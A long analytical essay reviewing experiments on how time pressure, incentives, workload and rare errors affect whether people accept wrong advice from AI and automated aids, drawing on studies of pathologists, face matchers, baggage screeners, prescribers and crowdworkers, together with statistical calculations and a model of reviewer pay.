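The experiment also can't show what effect the explanations had, because the chatbot always gave a short rationale. Shaw and Nave did not compare this with a bare recommendation or a more persuasive rationale.

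### Logic puzzles with the advice already on screen

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence that time pressure makes people accept wrong AI advice more often. Participants prescribed medicines to imaginary aliens, using each alien's list of symptoms and its own rules about which medicines treated them. The AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, one that worked but was not the best 20%, and a wrong one 20%. As a short explanation, it gave a further symptom that supposedly followed from the rules, and participants could check whether it did.

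In the main experiment, which had 316 participants, some saw a timer with a recommended limit of sixty seconds per alien. The timer turned red at zero, but they could still answer. When the advice appeared together with the puzzle, people with a timer accepted wrong or second-best advice 59% of the time, compared with 41% for people without one (p = 0.008).

Under the time limit, people with AI advice accepted more of its mistakes, but their accuracy barely fell. On a scale that gave half credit for the second-best medicine, their average score went from 0.77 to 0.74, while the time per alien dropped from 76 to 41 seconds. The timer would probably look like an improvement to someone who saw only those two results. The average score of people working without AI fell much more, from 0.66 to 0.51, so the advice still helped hurried people overall.

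The 59% includes second-best medicines, so it is not quite a wrong-acceptance rate. Participants could easily confirm that these medicines worked, and accepting one may have been a reasonable way to save time. Separating deference from a reduced ability to tell better suggestions from worse ones would also require the acceptance rate for the best medicines.

In an earlier experiment with 159 people, Swaroop and colleagues found a smaller rise, from 51% to 56%, that was not significant (p = 0.13). In that version, each person alternated between five-minute blocks with and without a timer. After one block with the timer, people kept working fast even without it, which made the two conditions harder to compare. If evaluators behave the same way, easing a quota might not immediately restore careful checking.

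Time pressure increased acceptance of bad advice in the medicine experiment but not in Shaw and Nave's. One likely reason is that the recommended medicine was already on screen, so accepting it saved time, whereas asking the chatbot used up some of the thirty seconds. Acceptance also had more room to rise in the medicine experiment, where unhurried people accepted bad advice 41% of the time, compared with 75% in Shaw and Nave's. Blank answers may also have hidden a rise in Shaw and Nave's data.

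When in the task people run short of time also seems to matter. Some of Swaroop's participants had to answer before they saw the advice, and their acceptance of bad advice rose only from 36% to 44% under time pressure, an increase Swaroop and colleagues call marginal. They also cite Cao and colleagues, who found that people given less time to reconsider a first answer usually relied on the AI less. This may be because people who already have an answer can save time by keeping it.

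In the alien experiment, some participants got advice up front on only some of the puzzles. Without a timer, they accepted bad advice more often than people who got it every time, but with a timer this difference disappeared. Swaroop and colleagues suggest that time pressure had already raised acceptance, so getting advice less often had no further effect. Persuasive explanations might likewise have little added effect on hurried people who already accept most of what they see.

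### When people get access to the model

Removing a time limit may not help much if people begin with the AI's view of a problem. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) had 393 people play city councillors deciding whether to accept a company's offer to settle a water contamination case. Participants read seven documents of varying reliability and wrote an essay defending their decision. They had either ten or thirty minutes, and could use a chatbot for the first third of that time, the last third, all of it, or none of it. Essays earned points for valid arguments and for citing and assessing the sources.

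| Chatbot access | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Late | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| None | 2.75 | 5.76 |

With ten minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start did significantly better than those who got it late. With thirty minutes the order reversed, though no two groups differed significantly. The clearer result is that the extra twenty minutes raised scores by three to four points for people who started on their own, but by only about one point for people who started with the chatbot.

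This experiment did not measure how often people accept wrong answers, because Zhi and colleagues did not vary whether the chatbot was right, and in their tests they never found it misrepresenting the documents. But people with the chatbot did worse at some things an evaluator would need to catch an error. Among people given thirty minutes, those who had the chatbot throughout remembered less of the documents than those without it. They also judged the trustworthiness of only 34% of the documents correctly, compared with 44% for people working alone.

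### Payment, penalties and feedback

Shaw and Nave's Study 3 tested whether people would resist wrong advice if they had more reason to. They paid 238 people $0.20 for each correct answer, with an entry in a $20 lottery, and told them immediately after each question whether they had got it right. Another 212 people got neither the payment nor the feedback. Neither group had a time limit. With payment and feedback, acceptance of wrong advice fell from 80.0% to 57.7%, while acceptance of right advice rose from 87.6% to 92.2%.

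On these figures, d' rose from 0.31 to 1.22, while c moved only from −1.00 to −0.81. Participants were much better at telling when the chatbot was wrong, rather than just more suspicious of it, presumably because they worked harder on the puzzles. Even so, they answered only 45.5% of the questions correctly when it was wrong, compared with 64.2% on the question they had to answer alone.

The experiment combined payment with feedback, so it can't show which of them helped. Feedback may have mattered a good deal, because the chatbot was wrong about half the time, so a few questions were enough to show that it needed checking.

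Few evaluators learn immediately whether a judgement was right, because an employer who already knew the answer would hardly need the judgement. Programmers may come closest, since a failing test can expose a bad suggestion within seconds. Doctors may not learn that a diagnosis was wrong until weeks later, if at all. Employers could include questions with known answers among those given to people who rate chatbot answers, but such questions are hardest to prepare for the difficult outputs where evaluators most need practice.

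Rewards for accuracy may do less on their own. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that this effect persisted when participants had an incentive to be accurate. Constantin's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* (2026) reports that access to AI advice cut the share of "I don't know" answers from 44% to 3% and accuracy from 27% to 9%. If those shares cover the same set of answers, wrong answers rose from 29% to 88%. Street and Kingstone's work on belief suggested that an "unsure" button could prevent some wrong acceptances, but people may rarely press it when an AI has just offered an answer. The figures Constantin reports compare people with and without AI advice and do not measure the effect of time pressure.

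Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, varied the stakes, the time limit and the explanation in one experiment. They had 302 crowdworkers decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, a task much like the annotation work behind many language datasets. The workers judged each review alone and then again after seeing an AI's verdict, which was wrong half the time. Each worker did the task under three payment schemes. The first paid a $0.50 bonus per correct answer, the second paid the same but deducted $0.80 for each mistake, and the third paid the bonus only for correct answers given within thirty seconds. One group saw only the AI's verdict, another saw the verdict with the influential words highlighted, and a third saw the verdict with a reason written by ChatGPT. ChatGPT wrote its reasons to support the verdict even when the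 verdict was wrong.

Under the threat of losing money, people spent 40% longer on their first judgement and 10% longer on the advice, but did no better. When the AI wrongly contradicted a correct first judgement, they kept that judgement less often than without the threat, by 6% with no explanation and 8% with a reason from ChatGPT. Extra effort probably helped in Study 3 because anyone who thinks long enough about the bat-and-ball problem has a fair chance of solving it. The signs of a fake review are much less clear, and Haduong and Smith gave no feedback after the practice round.

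The time limit did more harm than the penalty. Under the 30-second limit, people spent about 20 seconds on each review, compared with 30 without it, and they gave up more of their correct judgements when the AI was wrong. Haduong and Smith conclude that hurried people relied more on the AI, and one participant recalled just going along with it on the timed reviews. But in the groups that saw explanations, hurried people were also less likely to switch from a wrong judgement to the AI's right one. More deference should have made them switch more often in both cases. The pattern looks more like they became worse at telling right advice from wrong, although the drop in switching to right advice was not statistically reliable.

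Explanations and hurry may also interact. Without the limit or the penalty, ChatGPT's reasons helped people take right advice and resist wrong advice, but pressure cancelled out that benefit. Hurried people who saw highlighted words resisted wrong advice less often than hurried people who saw no explanation. However, Haduong and Smith did not formally test these combinations, and each person saw only four wrong verdicts under each set of conditions. People working alone get about 55% of these reviews right, so they had little skill for hurry to impair, unlike pathologists or baggage screeners working to a countdown.

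## Pathologists, face matchers and baggage screeners working to a countdown

Before a laboratory runs a genetic test on a tumour sample, a pathologist estimates what percentage of its cells are tumour cells, because a sample with too little tumour DNA can give a false negative. Pathologists usually estimate by eye, since counting the cells takes too long, and their estimates vary widely. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) used this task to test whether time pressure makes trained people accept more wrong advice.

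For *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues recruited 28 experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years of experience. Each expert estimated the tumour cell percentage in 20 images, first without AI and again two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. In both rounds, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. These images blurred once three-quarters of the time had passed, but participants could still submit an answer after the countdown ended.

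The advice came from a real image-recognition model, which was very accurate on about half of the images and made large errors on many of the others. It included no written argument, but the screen showed the tumour cell and the non-tumour cell that the model had classified with the most confidence, and participants could switch on coloured dots marking the cells it had detected. The display was the same with and without the countdown, so the experiment did not vary the explanation.

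Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as right if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true figure, because direct DNA sequencing requires at least 25% tumour cells. "Reliance" in the table is a version of the weight of advice that always lies between 0 and 1.

| | No countdown | Ten-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements overturned by wrong advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those cases | 19.4 points | 27.8 points |
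| Reliance in those cases | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Reliance in all cases | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Average error without AI | 13.6 points | 15.3 points |
| Average error with AI | 11.7 points | 12.2 points |

Under time pressure, experts relied on the AI significantly more, and it reduced their average error. Wrong advice overturned their correct judgements no more often than without time pressure, but when it did, they ended up further from the truth.

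### How errors can grow without becoming more frequent

The count of overturned judgements depends only on which side of 25% an estimate falls. Suppose 15% of the cells are tumour cells, a pathologist first estimates 20%, and the AI estimates 60%. If the pathologist moves 30% of the way towards the AI's estimate, the final estimate is 32%, and if they move half of the way, it is 40%. Each counts as one overturned judgement, but the error is 17 percentage points in the first case and 25 in the second.

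A small rise in reliance on advice adds new cases only when the final estimate would otherwise have fallen just short of the threshold. For example, a pathologist who starts at 15% and sees advice of 34% ends at 24.3% if the advice gets a weight of 0.49, and at 25.5% if it gets 0.55. Few estimates fall in such a narrow band, so the frequency of these cases can stay level while the average error grows.

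But the extra reliance can't explain the whole rise in error. In the overturned cases, reliance rose by 0.07 and the average error by 8.4 points. An extra weight of 0.07 would move an estimate 8.4 points further only if the AI's advice were 120 points from the first estimate, and the scale runs from 0 to 100. The hurried cases must have differed in other ways; the AI may have been further off in them, for instance. The rise may also be due to chance. With only 19 cases in each condition and the spread that Rosbach and colleagues report, the 8.4-point difference has a standard error of about 6 points.

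The finding that the frequency stayed the same is no more certain. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference between 19 in 280 and 19 in 280 runs from about −4 to +4 percentage points. Since the rate itself is only 7%, time pressure could have raised it by more than half without the experiment showing it. The first estimates of the hurried images were also made under time pressure and were less accurate, so the AI probably had fewer correct judgements to overturn, and 19 out of a smaller number would be a higher rate.

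Some of these changes of mind may have had nothing to do with the AI. A pathologist who says 22% one week might say 28% two weeks later without any advice, and no group repeated the task without AI advice to show how often this happens. The reliance measure also ignores the direction of a change. A pathologist who starts at 40%, sees advice of 60% and ends at 30% has moved away from the AI but still scores 0.25. If hurry makes estimates less consistent, it can raise this score without any increase in deference. In their extended analysis, Rosbach and colleagues also used a regression, which does account for direction. The weight on the AI's estimate was 0.41 without the countdown and 0.48 with it, while the weight on the pathologist's own estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. This supports the finding of greater reliance, but a hurried first estimate is also a poorer guide to the pathologist's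 opinion two weeks later, which would lower its weight even without more deference.

Counting overturned judgements leaves out a common way of accepting a wrong answer, which is to have made the same mistake already. Rosbach and colleagues cite a study of ear infections in which hardly any doctors changed a wrong diagnosis after an AI agreed with it, and these cases made up two-thirds of all the errors. Among their own pathologists' wrong estimates, the AI's advice had a weight of 0.60 when it was close to the first estimate and wrong in the same direction, and 0.43 when it was more than 15 points away. (When two numbers are close together, a regression has trouble telling which one a person followed, so the 0.60 is uncertain.)

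The researchers expected time pressure to strengthen this confirmation bias, since people short of time tend to fall back on what they already believe. Instead, it weakened the link between two distances: how far the AI's advice was from the first estimate, and how far the final estimate was from the advice. But greater reliance on the AI would produce that result on its own, because people who give the advice more weight end up closer to it, however far away they started.

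### Faces shown for two seconds

In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) used recommendations without explanations. They asked 129 Americans whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. Each participant judged 78 pairs, some shown for two seconds, some for five and some for ten. After giving a first answer, participants saw the word "same" or "different" from a simulated facial recognition system, then gave a final answer without seeing the faces again. They knew the system was right 92.3% of the time.

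The reported averages imply that the accuracy of participants' first answers fell from about 68% with ten seconds to 63% with two. The system's advice raised accuracy to 79.8% and 77.6% respectively, still well below what the system achieved alone. Participants changed their answer on 14.8% of the pairs with ten seconds and 17.7% with two, a significant difference that Hua and colleagues describe as greater reliance.

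They also point out that people whose first answers are less accurate disagree with an accurate system more often, and so have more chances to switch to its answer. This seems to account for nearly all of the increase in switching under the shorter time limit. A rough calculation from the averages suggests that participants disagreed with the system on about 32% of the pairs when they had ten seconds and 36% when they had two, and switched in a little under half of those disagreements in both conditions.

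The system gave wrong advice on only two pairs per time limit. After seeing that advice, participants lost 31.1% of their initial accuracy on those pairs with a ten-second limit, 45.3% with five seconds and 44.4% with two. The effect of time pressure on this loss was not statistically significant (p = 0.290).

Part of the reason is that the test compared losses in percentage points, and hurried people had fewer correct answers to lose. Suppose 50% of unhurried first answers were right and people gave up 31% of those, while 38% of hurried first answers were right and people gave up 44% of those. (The 50% and 38% are invented.) The losses would be nearly equal, at 15.5 and 16.7 points, even though hurried people gave up a much larger share of their correct answers. Hua and colleagues mention the larger proportional loss but did not test it separately.

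The researchers don't report how often participants accepted wrong answers under each time limit, but the number of switches allows an estimate for all three limits combined. Participants ended with the system's wrong answer about three-quarters of the time, and in more than half of all cases they had already given that answer before seeing the advice. These pairs were probably hard for anyone, because the researchers had picked the ones that were the closest calls for a real recognition network.

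When the advice was wrong, participants switched to it on 33% of the pairs where their first answer was a guess and on 7% of those where they had been "definitely" sure. Time pressure might therefore do more harm when it leaves evaluators unsure of their own answers. The faces had gone by the time the advice appeared, so participants couldn't check it against them. An evaluator who still has the output on the screen can look again until time runs out.

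### Weapons in X-ray images

Baggage screeners have the evidence in front of them when they get advice. Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, measured how much of it people look at. They showed novices X-ray images of bags, greyed out except for a small window that participants moved with the mouse. Participants had either five or ten seconds to decide whether a bag contained a gun or a knife. In half of the trials, an automated aid first indicated whether it had found a threat. The aid was right 85% of the time, and most of its errors were false alarms, as is usual for safety equipment. Each participant got 18 wrong recommendations, of which 16 flagged a harmless bag and two missed a weapon.

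Accuracy was 90.4% with ten seconds and 83.7% with five. A measure of discrimination similar to d' fell from 2.81 to 1.96, so hurried participants were much worse at telling dangerous bags from safe ones. They also leaned further towards calling a bag safe, but this may be partly because a bag counted as "safe" if time ran out.

The time limit had much the same effect with and without the aid, and Rieger and colleagues found no evidence that hurried people depended on it more. But they inferred this mainly from overall performance, which is weak evidence here because the aid was right 85% of the time and hurried people about 84%. If hurried people had followed the aid more, they would have gained about as much from its right recommendations as they lost from its wrong ones, and their overall accuracy would hardly have changed. Their tendency to report threats is better evidence, because the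 aid raised many false alarms and following it more should have made them report more threats. There was no sign that hurry had this effect either. They do not report how often each group accepted the wrong recommendations.

Participants were less accurate with the aid (86.3%) than without it (88.3%). The averages imply that they wrongly stopped about 17% of harmless bags with the aid, compared with 13% without. They also uncovered less of a harmless bag when they had the aid. This is close to the definition of automation bias, because the advice replaced some of their searching.

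Hurried participants also searched selectively. The experimenters had put 70% of the weapons in the same quarter of the image. With five seconds to search, participants were 4.8 points more accurate when a weapon was in that quarter than when it was elsewhere. With ten seconds, its position made no difference to accuracy. If people who check AI outputs behave the same way, time pressure will reduce their accuracy most when an error is somewhere they don't normally look.

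### Why findings on hurry and reliance conflict

Earlier work by Rice and others found clearer effects. According to Rosbach and colleagues, *Automation dependency and performance gains under time pressure* (Rice, Hughes and colleagues, 2008) found that people depended more on automation when time was short. *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (Rice, Keller and colleagues, 2009) varied both the time available and the reliability of an aid that helped people find targets in a simulated drone task. Hurried participants again depended more on the aid, which improved their performance when the aid was highly reliable and worsened it when it was not.

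Rieger and colleagues note one difference, which is that the earlier experiments used much stronger time pressure. This may have left participants with little choice but to follow the aid. Their own participants had five seconds and could still find most of the weapons.

Another is how good the aid was compared with the person. *Retention of a time pressure heuristic in a target identification task* (2010), a later experiment by Rice's group, used an aid that was right 95% of the time, so anyone whose own judgement got worse under pressure had good reason to follow it. The unhurried baggage screeners were better than their aid and the hurried ones were about equal to it, so they had little to gain from relying on it more. Relying more on advice when hurried can be sensible rather than careless if hurry makes a person's own judgement worse. It leads to mistakes when the advice is wrong in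 the same cases that hurry makes hard to check.

The studies also measure reliance in different ways. The pathologists moved their estimates further towards the AI's. The face matchers switched more often, but mostly because they disagreed with the system more often. The baggage experiment tested whether the aid changed the effect of the time limit on performance. The same change in behaviour could count as more reliance by one measure and as no change by another.

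Measuring how accurately people use advice avoids some of this confusion. In Tatasciore and Loft's *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure on automation use?* (2024), people accepted or rejected automated advice about which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission. They used the advice less accurately when they had 12 seconds than when they had 25, and they caught fewer of its errors. This fits the headline experiments, in which hurry mainly made people worse at telling true from false. Tatasciore and Loft also varied transparency, meaning how much the system showed about the basis for its advice, and people used the advice more accurately when transparency was higher. So additional information can help an evaluator, at least when it is meant to show how the system reached its advice and not to win agreement.

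A countdown may also be the wrong kind of time pressure to study. Rosbach and colleagues point out that pathologists feel pressed for time because of the number of specimens waiting, not because they have a ten-second limit for each. Hua and colleagues cite evidence that a limit for a whole session can do more harm than a limit for each item. A session limit lets people decide where to save time, and they may save it on the cases that most need checking.

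### How many wrong recommendations an experiment needs

The experiments with pathologists, face matchers and baggage screeners, unlike Tatasciore and Loft's, found no significant rise in the acceptance of wrong advice under time pressure, but that is weak evidence against one. Only the wrong recommendations can show whether people accept more of them, and most experiments contain few. Suppose hurry raises the wrong-acceptance rate from 30% to 40%, which would matter a great deal in practice. The number of judgements of wrong advice needed in each condition is roughly:

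n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.30, p₂ is 0.40 and p̄ is their average, 0.35. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. Each condition therefore needs about 356 independent judgements. Detecting a rise from 30% to 35% would take about 1,400 per condition.

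| | People | Judgements of wrong advice, hurried | Judgements of wrong advice, unhurried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosbach and colleagues | 28 | about 140 at most | about 140 at most |
| Hua and colleagues | 129 | 258 (two seconds) | 258 (ten seconds) |
| Rieger and colleagues | 45 | 378 | 432 |

The figure for the pathologists assumes that the AI was on the wrong side of the threshold for at most half of the images, because it was highly accurate on the other half. Even if all the pathologists' judgements were independent, their experiment would have had only about a 40% chance of detecting the rise, and the face-matching experiment would have had about a 65% chance.

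The 378 hurried judgements in the baggage experiment came from only 21 people. Someone who accepts one false alarm is more likely to accept the next, so 18 judgements from one person provide less information than one judgement from each of 18 people. The usual correction divides the total by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of judgements per person and ρ is the correlation between them. Assuming a modest correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 2.7. The experiment then had the equivalent of about 140 hurried and 160 unhurried independent judgements, less than half of what it needed, although the uncorrected totals appear large enough.

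This correction doesn't apply in the same way to the other two experiments, because each participant worked under every time limit. Comparing people with themselves removes stable differences between people, so those experiments may be somewhat more sensitive than the raw numbers suggest. But both used few test items. All the wrong advice in the face-matching experiment concerned the same six pairs of faces, and the pathologists all judged the same 20 images, so a few unusual items could hide or create an effect. Shaw and Nave's thirty-second chatbot experiment had far more wrong advice, but participants chose when to ask for advice.

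Testing whether a persuasive explanation makes time pressure more harmful would take even larger experiments. The test needs four conditions instead of two, and the difference between two differences is harder to measure than either one. Detecting a ten-point interaction takes roughly twice as many judgements in each condition, or about 2,800 judgements of wrong advice in total, compared with 712.

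Collecting enough wrong recommendations is expensive when the system is realistically accurate. A system that is right 92.3% of the time has to give about 4,600 recommendations per condition to produce 356 wrong ones. Researchers can save money by making the system wrong half the time, but participants may then learn to distrust it, as people did when Claude argued for wrong quiz answers.

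## High review volume: prescribing alerts, long task series and code review

A queue of work, such as a pathologist's specimens, may lead reviewers to accept more wrong outputs in two ways. In signal detection terms, tiredness should mainly reduce discrimination, the ability to tell correct outputs from wrong ones. Reviewers who expect the next output to be correct because the last fifty were should also become more biased towards accepting it.

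### Prescribing with unreliable alerts

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, the experiment with 120 medical students, tested whether more demanding cases make people follow more wrong advice. Each student prescribed for nine imaginary patients from lists of requested medicines, each of which included one that was dangerous for that patient. Simple cases had three medicines, and complex cases had eight, with more symptoms, test results and allergies to check them against. In some of the simple cases, the student was also interrupted to calculate a dose.

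For each kind of case, students worked once with correct alerts, once with incorrect ones and once with none. The incorrect system missed the dangerous medicine and flagged a safe one, so following its advice meant leaving out a medicine the patient needed. Students knew the alerts were occasionally wrong and could check them in a built-in drug reference.

| | Simple | Simple, interrupted | Complex |
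|---|---|---|---|
| Left out the safe medicine after a false alarm | 69.2% | 59.5% | 64.2% |
| Left out the safe medicine with no alert system | 3.3% | 6.0% | 12.5% |
| Missed the dangerous medicine with the incorrect system | 79.2% | 79.3% | 75.0% |
| Missed the dangerous medicine with no alert system | 45.8% | 54.8% | 48.3% |
| Missed the dangerous medicine despite a correct alert | 7.5% | 8.2% | 9.2% |

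The first row is the wrong-acceptance rate. Most students followed the false alarm, but neither complexity nor the interruption made them significantly more likely to do so. A cautious 95% confidence interval for the effect of complexity runs from a fall of 17 points to a rise of 7, so the experiment makes a large increase unlikely. Comparing false alarms with correct alerts gives a d' of roughly 0.95 for both simple and complex cases, with c going from about −0.97 to −0.85. (These are rough values, because an alert appeared only once a student had entered the medicine, and a few never did.)

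The complex cases may not have been complex enough, since without an alert system, students missed about as many dangerous medicines in them as in the simple ones. Students also had no time limit, so they could handle some of the extra work by taking longer. A typical complex case took five and a half minutes, compared with under three for a simple one.

### The effort of checking

*Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera, 2019), a later analysis of the same experiment, examined the log of when students opened the drug reference. When they used it, students spent 33.6% of their time there in simple cases, which had three medicines to check, and 19.5% in complex cases, which had eight. Given typical case times, they spent about a minute checking in both kinds of case.

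Complexity didn't raise the wrong-acceptance rate, although this thinning out seems like the kind that should let more wrong advice through. A false alarm concerned a single medicine, so checking it took one entry in the reference, however many other medicines were on the list. The rate possibly didn't rise because students were about as likely to open that entry in complex cases as in simple ones.

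The alert system reduced checking. Students spent 34% of their time in the reference when they had no alerts, 26.6% with incorrect alerts and 18.2% with correct ones. Those who didn't open the relevant entry were more likely to follow the false alarm. But students chose whether to check, so the more capable ones may have both checked more and made fewer mistakes. Of those who did open the entry, 45.9% still followed a false alarm that it contradicted.

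In a 2018 analysis that Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera summarise, students who missed dangerous medicines had a significantly lower cognitive load than those who caught them, the opposite of what we would expect if overload had caused the mistakes. The students who missed them had probably put in less effort because they were relying on the system to warn them. There was no such difference for students who followed false alarms, so the evidence that low effort causes errors is stronger for omissions than for accepting wrong advice.

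Researchers used to associate complacency about automation mainly with multitasking, and Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), links it to situations in which manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. Lyell and Coiera reviewed 40 studies in *Automation bias and verification complexity* (2017) and found automation bias in single tasks too. These tasks typically involved diagnosis rather than monitoring, and it was hard to verify whether the automation was right. They concluded that the bias is associated with how demanding the decision itself is and does not depend on multitasking. The conclusion rests on comparisons between different kinds of studies, few of which tested statistically whether people made more errors with the automation than without it.

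If Lyell and Coiera are right, the length of a queue matters less than the work needed to check each item. Checking a drug alert means looking up one reference entry, while checking a chatbot's answer with nine statistics may take nine searches.

### When clinicians ignore the advice

In hospital software, high volume can also lead people to dismiss advice instead of following it. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) analysed three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City. The clinicians received more than 1.2 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and roughly 326,000 alerts about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician accepted about a fifth of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts.

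Clinicians' acceptance rate was 30% lower for each additional reminder they received per visit. It was also 10% lower for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year.

Near the typical values, this implies that the number of accepted reminders hardly changed. A clinician who accepts 20% of three reminders per visit accepts 0.60 on average. With a fourth reminder, the rate falls to 14%, and the average is 0.56. This may be because clinicians had time to act on about one reminder every other visit, however many appeared.

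The number of patients a clinician saw in a year made no difference to alert acceptance. But a yearly total is a poor measure of hurry, since a part-time clinician with few patients may be just as rushed on working days. Ancker and colleagues also tested whether clinicians get used to an alert over time. Acceptance peaked early and then declined for only one of six new reminders, the one for flu vaccination, probably because later patients had already had the vaccine elsewhere.

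The researchers observed differences in volume but did not assign them, and they did not vary the wording of the reminders. They also didn't report how often clinicians accepted wrong alerts, because they couldn't check which of the more than a million alerts were right. Clinicians often have good reasons to override an alert.

Whether high volume leads reviewers to ignore items or to approve them without checking probably depends on which response is quickest and which has usually been right. A clinician who opens a patient's record for another purpose can dismiss a reminder and continue the visit, and most such reminders have turned out not to matter. One participant in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described opening a record with "a very specific goal", for which an alert about resuscitation status was not a priority. For someone supervising an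 AI agent, approving is quickest because the agent can't continue until they do, and its actions have mostly been fine.

The prescribing software was closer to the second situation. The students had been told that the alerts were highly accurate, and they had to give a reason if they overrode an alert but not if they removed the medicine. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* cites Heudel and colleagues, who found that automation bias was especially strong where an interface encourages acceptance by default without asking for a justification. So the same tired person might dismiss a correct drug alert and, an hour later, approve a wrong summary of a patient's history.

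### Rare errors

People who search images for something rare, such as a weapon in a bag or a tumour on a scan, miss a larger share of the targets than they do when targets are common. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. An evaluator looking for the occasional wrong output is in a similar position, and signal detection theory predicts that the wrong-acceptance rate will rise as errors become rarer, even if the evaluator is alert and reasonable. To make as few mistakes as possible overall, the evaluator should set the threshold at:

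c = −(1/d') × ln(share of outputs that are right / share that are wrong)

This treats accepting a wrong output as exactly as bad as rejecting a right one. For the unhurried evaluator from the earlier example, with a d' of 2.17, it gives:

| Share of outputs that are wrong | Best c | Wrong outputs accepted | Right outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 14% | 86% |
| 10% | −1.01 | 47% | 98% |
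| 2% | −1.79 | 76% | 99.8% |

When errors are this rare, an evaluator who accepts three-quarters of the wrong outputs isn't necessarily careless, because a stricter threshold would add more rejections of right outputs than of wrong ones. The threshold should be stricter if a missed error does more harm than a false alarm, which is usually why there is a human evaluator. Someone who has got used to approving outputs may not make that adjustment.

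The calculation assumes that discrimination stays constant, but in practice it may fall too. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* says people are least likely to catch a system's errors when the system has generally been reliable and they are doing several tasks at once near the end of a shift. However, less effort doesn't necessarily mean more deference. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found that people put in less effort when an AI's prediction was confident, but still gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mostly because they overestimated their own accuracy.

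### Fifty biographies in a row

Many experiments on AI advice ask people to do dozens of similar tasks in one sitting, which might cause some of the overreliance they report. Zhang, Tong and colleagues, in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, tested this at LMU Munich by having 47 people read 50 short biographies and choose each person's occupation from five options, with an AI's prediction shown above the text. Some participants did all 50 in one session, while others did ten sessions of five, at least an hour apart. In each format, some participants also saw the words that influenced the prediction highlighted.

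Each block of five biographies included exactly one wrong prediction, and the order was random, so the researchers could follow the wrong-acceptance rate through the series. Their regression lines for people who did everything in one session without highlighting imply roughly these values:

| | First five tasks | Last five tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong predictions (F) | 47% | 60% |
| Followed right predictions (H) | 78% | 87% |
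| d' | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| c | −0.35 | −0.70 |
| Time per task | 24 seconds | 11 seconds |

The participants remained about as good at telling right predictions from wrong ones, but their leaning towards accepting doubled. This matches the pattern of evaluator A, whereas the headline experiments found the pattern of evaluator B. If both results hold up, a long queue and a short deadline can produce the same rise in wrong acceptances for different reasons. The estimates are uncertain because each condition had only about a dozen people and the values for H come from combining two regressions.

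Splitting the work into short sessions didn't reduce overreliance. One analysis found no significant difference between the two formats, and another found more overreliance in the short sessions. That counts against simple tiredness as the cause, since five biographies are too few to tire people. But participants complained about the number of sessions, so the short format may have been just as tiring. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people may instead trust an AI more the longer they use it, however the tasks are arranged.

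Highlighting made no overall difference to overreliance. In the short sessions, overreliance rose through the series with highlighting and fell slightly without it, which is weak evidence that explanations might add to the effect of volume. Zhang and colleagues warn against reading much into this because the sample was small, and highlighted words are also very different from a persuasive argument.

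### What it costs to keep someone checking

In a model of reviewer pay by the business-school researchers Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, an employer can't see how hard a reviewer checks and pays according to the results. As the AI makes fewer errors, the reviewer gains less from checking.

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, set out a general version. Suppose the AI is wrong with probability p, the reviewer puts in effort e at a personal cost k(e), and this effort catches an error with probability q(e). If the reviewer earns R for each correct output, the expected gain is:

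R × (1 − p + p × q(e)) − k(e)

The reviewer adds effort until a little more of it costs as much as it earns, which happens when R × p × q'(e) = k'(e). (The dashes mark the change in q and k for a small increase in effort.) The pay needed for a given level of effort is therefore:

R = k'(e) / (p × q'(e))

Halving the AI's error rate doubles the pay per right output needed to make a thorough check worth the reviewer's time. For example, suppose a thorough check takes six minutes of the reviewer's time, worth $2, and always finds an error if there is one. If one output in ten is wrong, a check has a 10% chance of correcting an error, so it is worth doing only if a right output pays at least $20. If one in a hundred is wrong, a right output has to pay at least $200, and the employer has to pay that for nearly every output.

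Yin and colleagues prove that more elaborate schemes have the same problem. If pay depends only on how accurate the outputs are, the payment needed to keep people checking grows without limit as p approaches zero, although it may grow more slowly than 1/p. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a summary of Bastani and Cachon's work, draws the odd conclusion that an organisation might reasonably prefer a less reliable AI because it keeps reviewers engaged.

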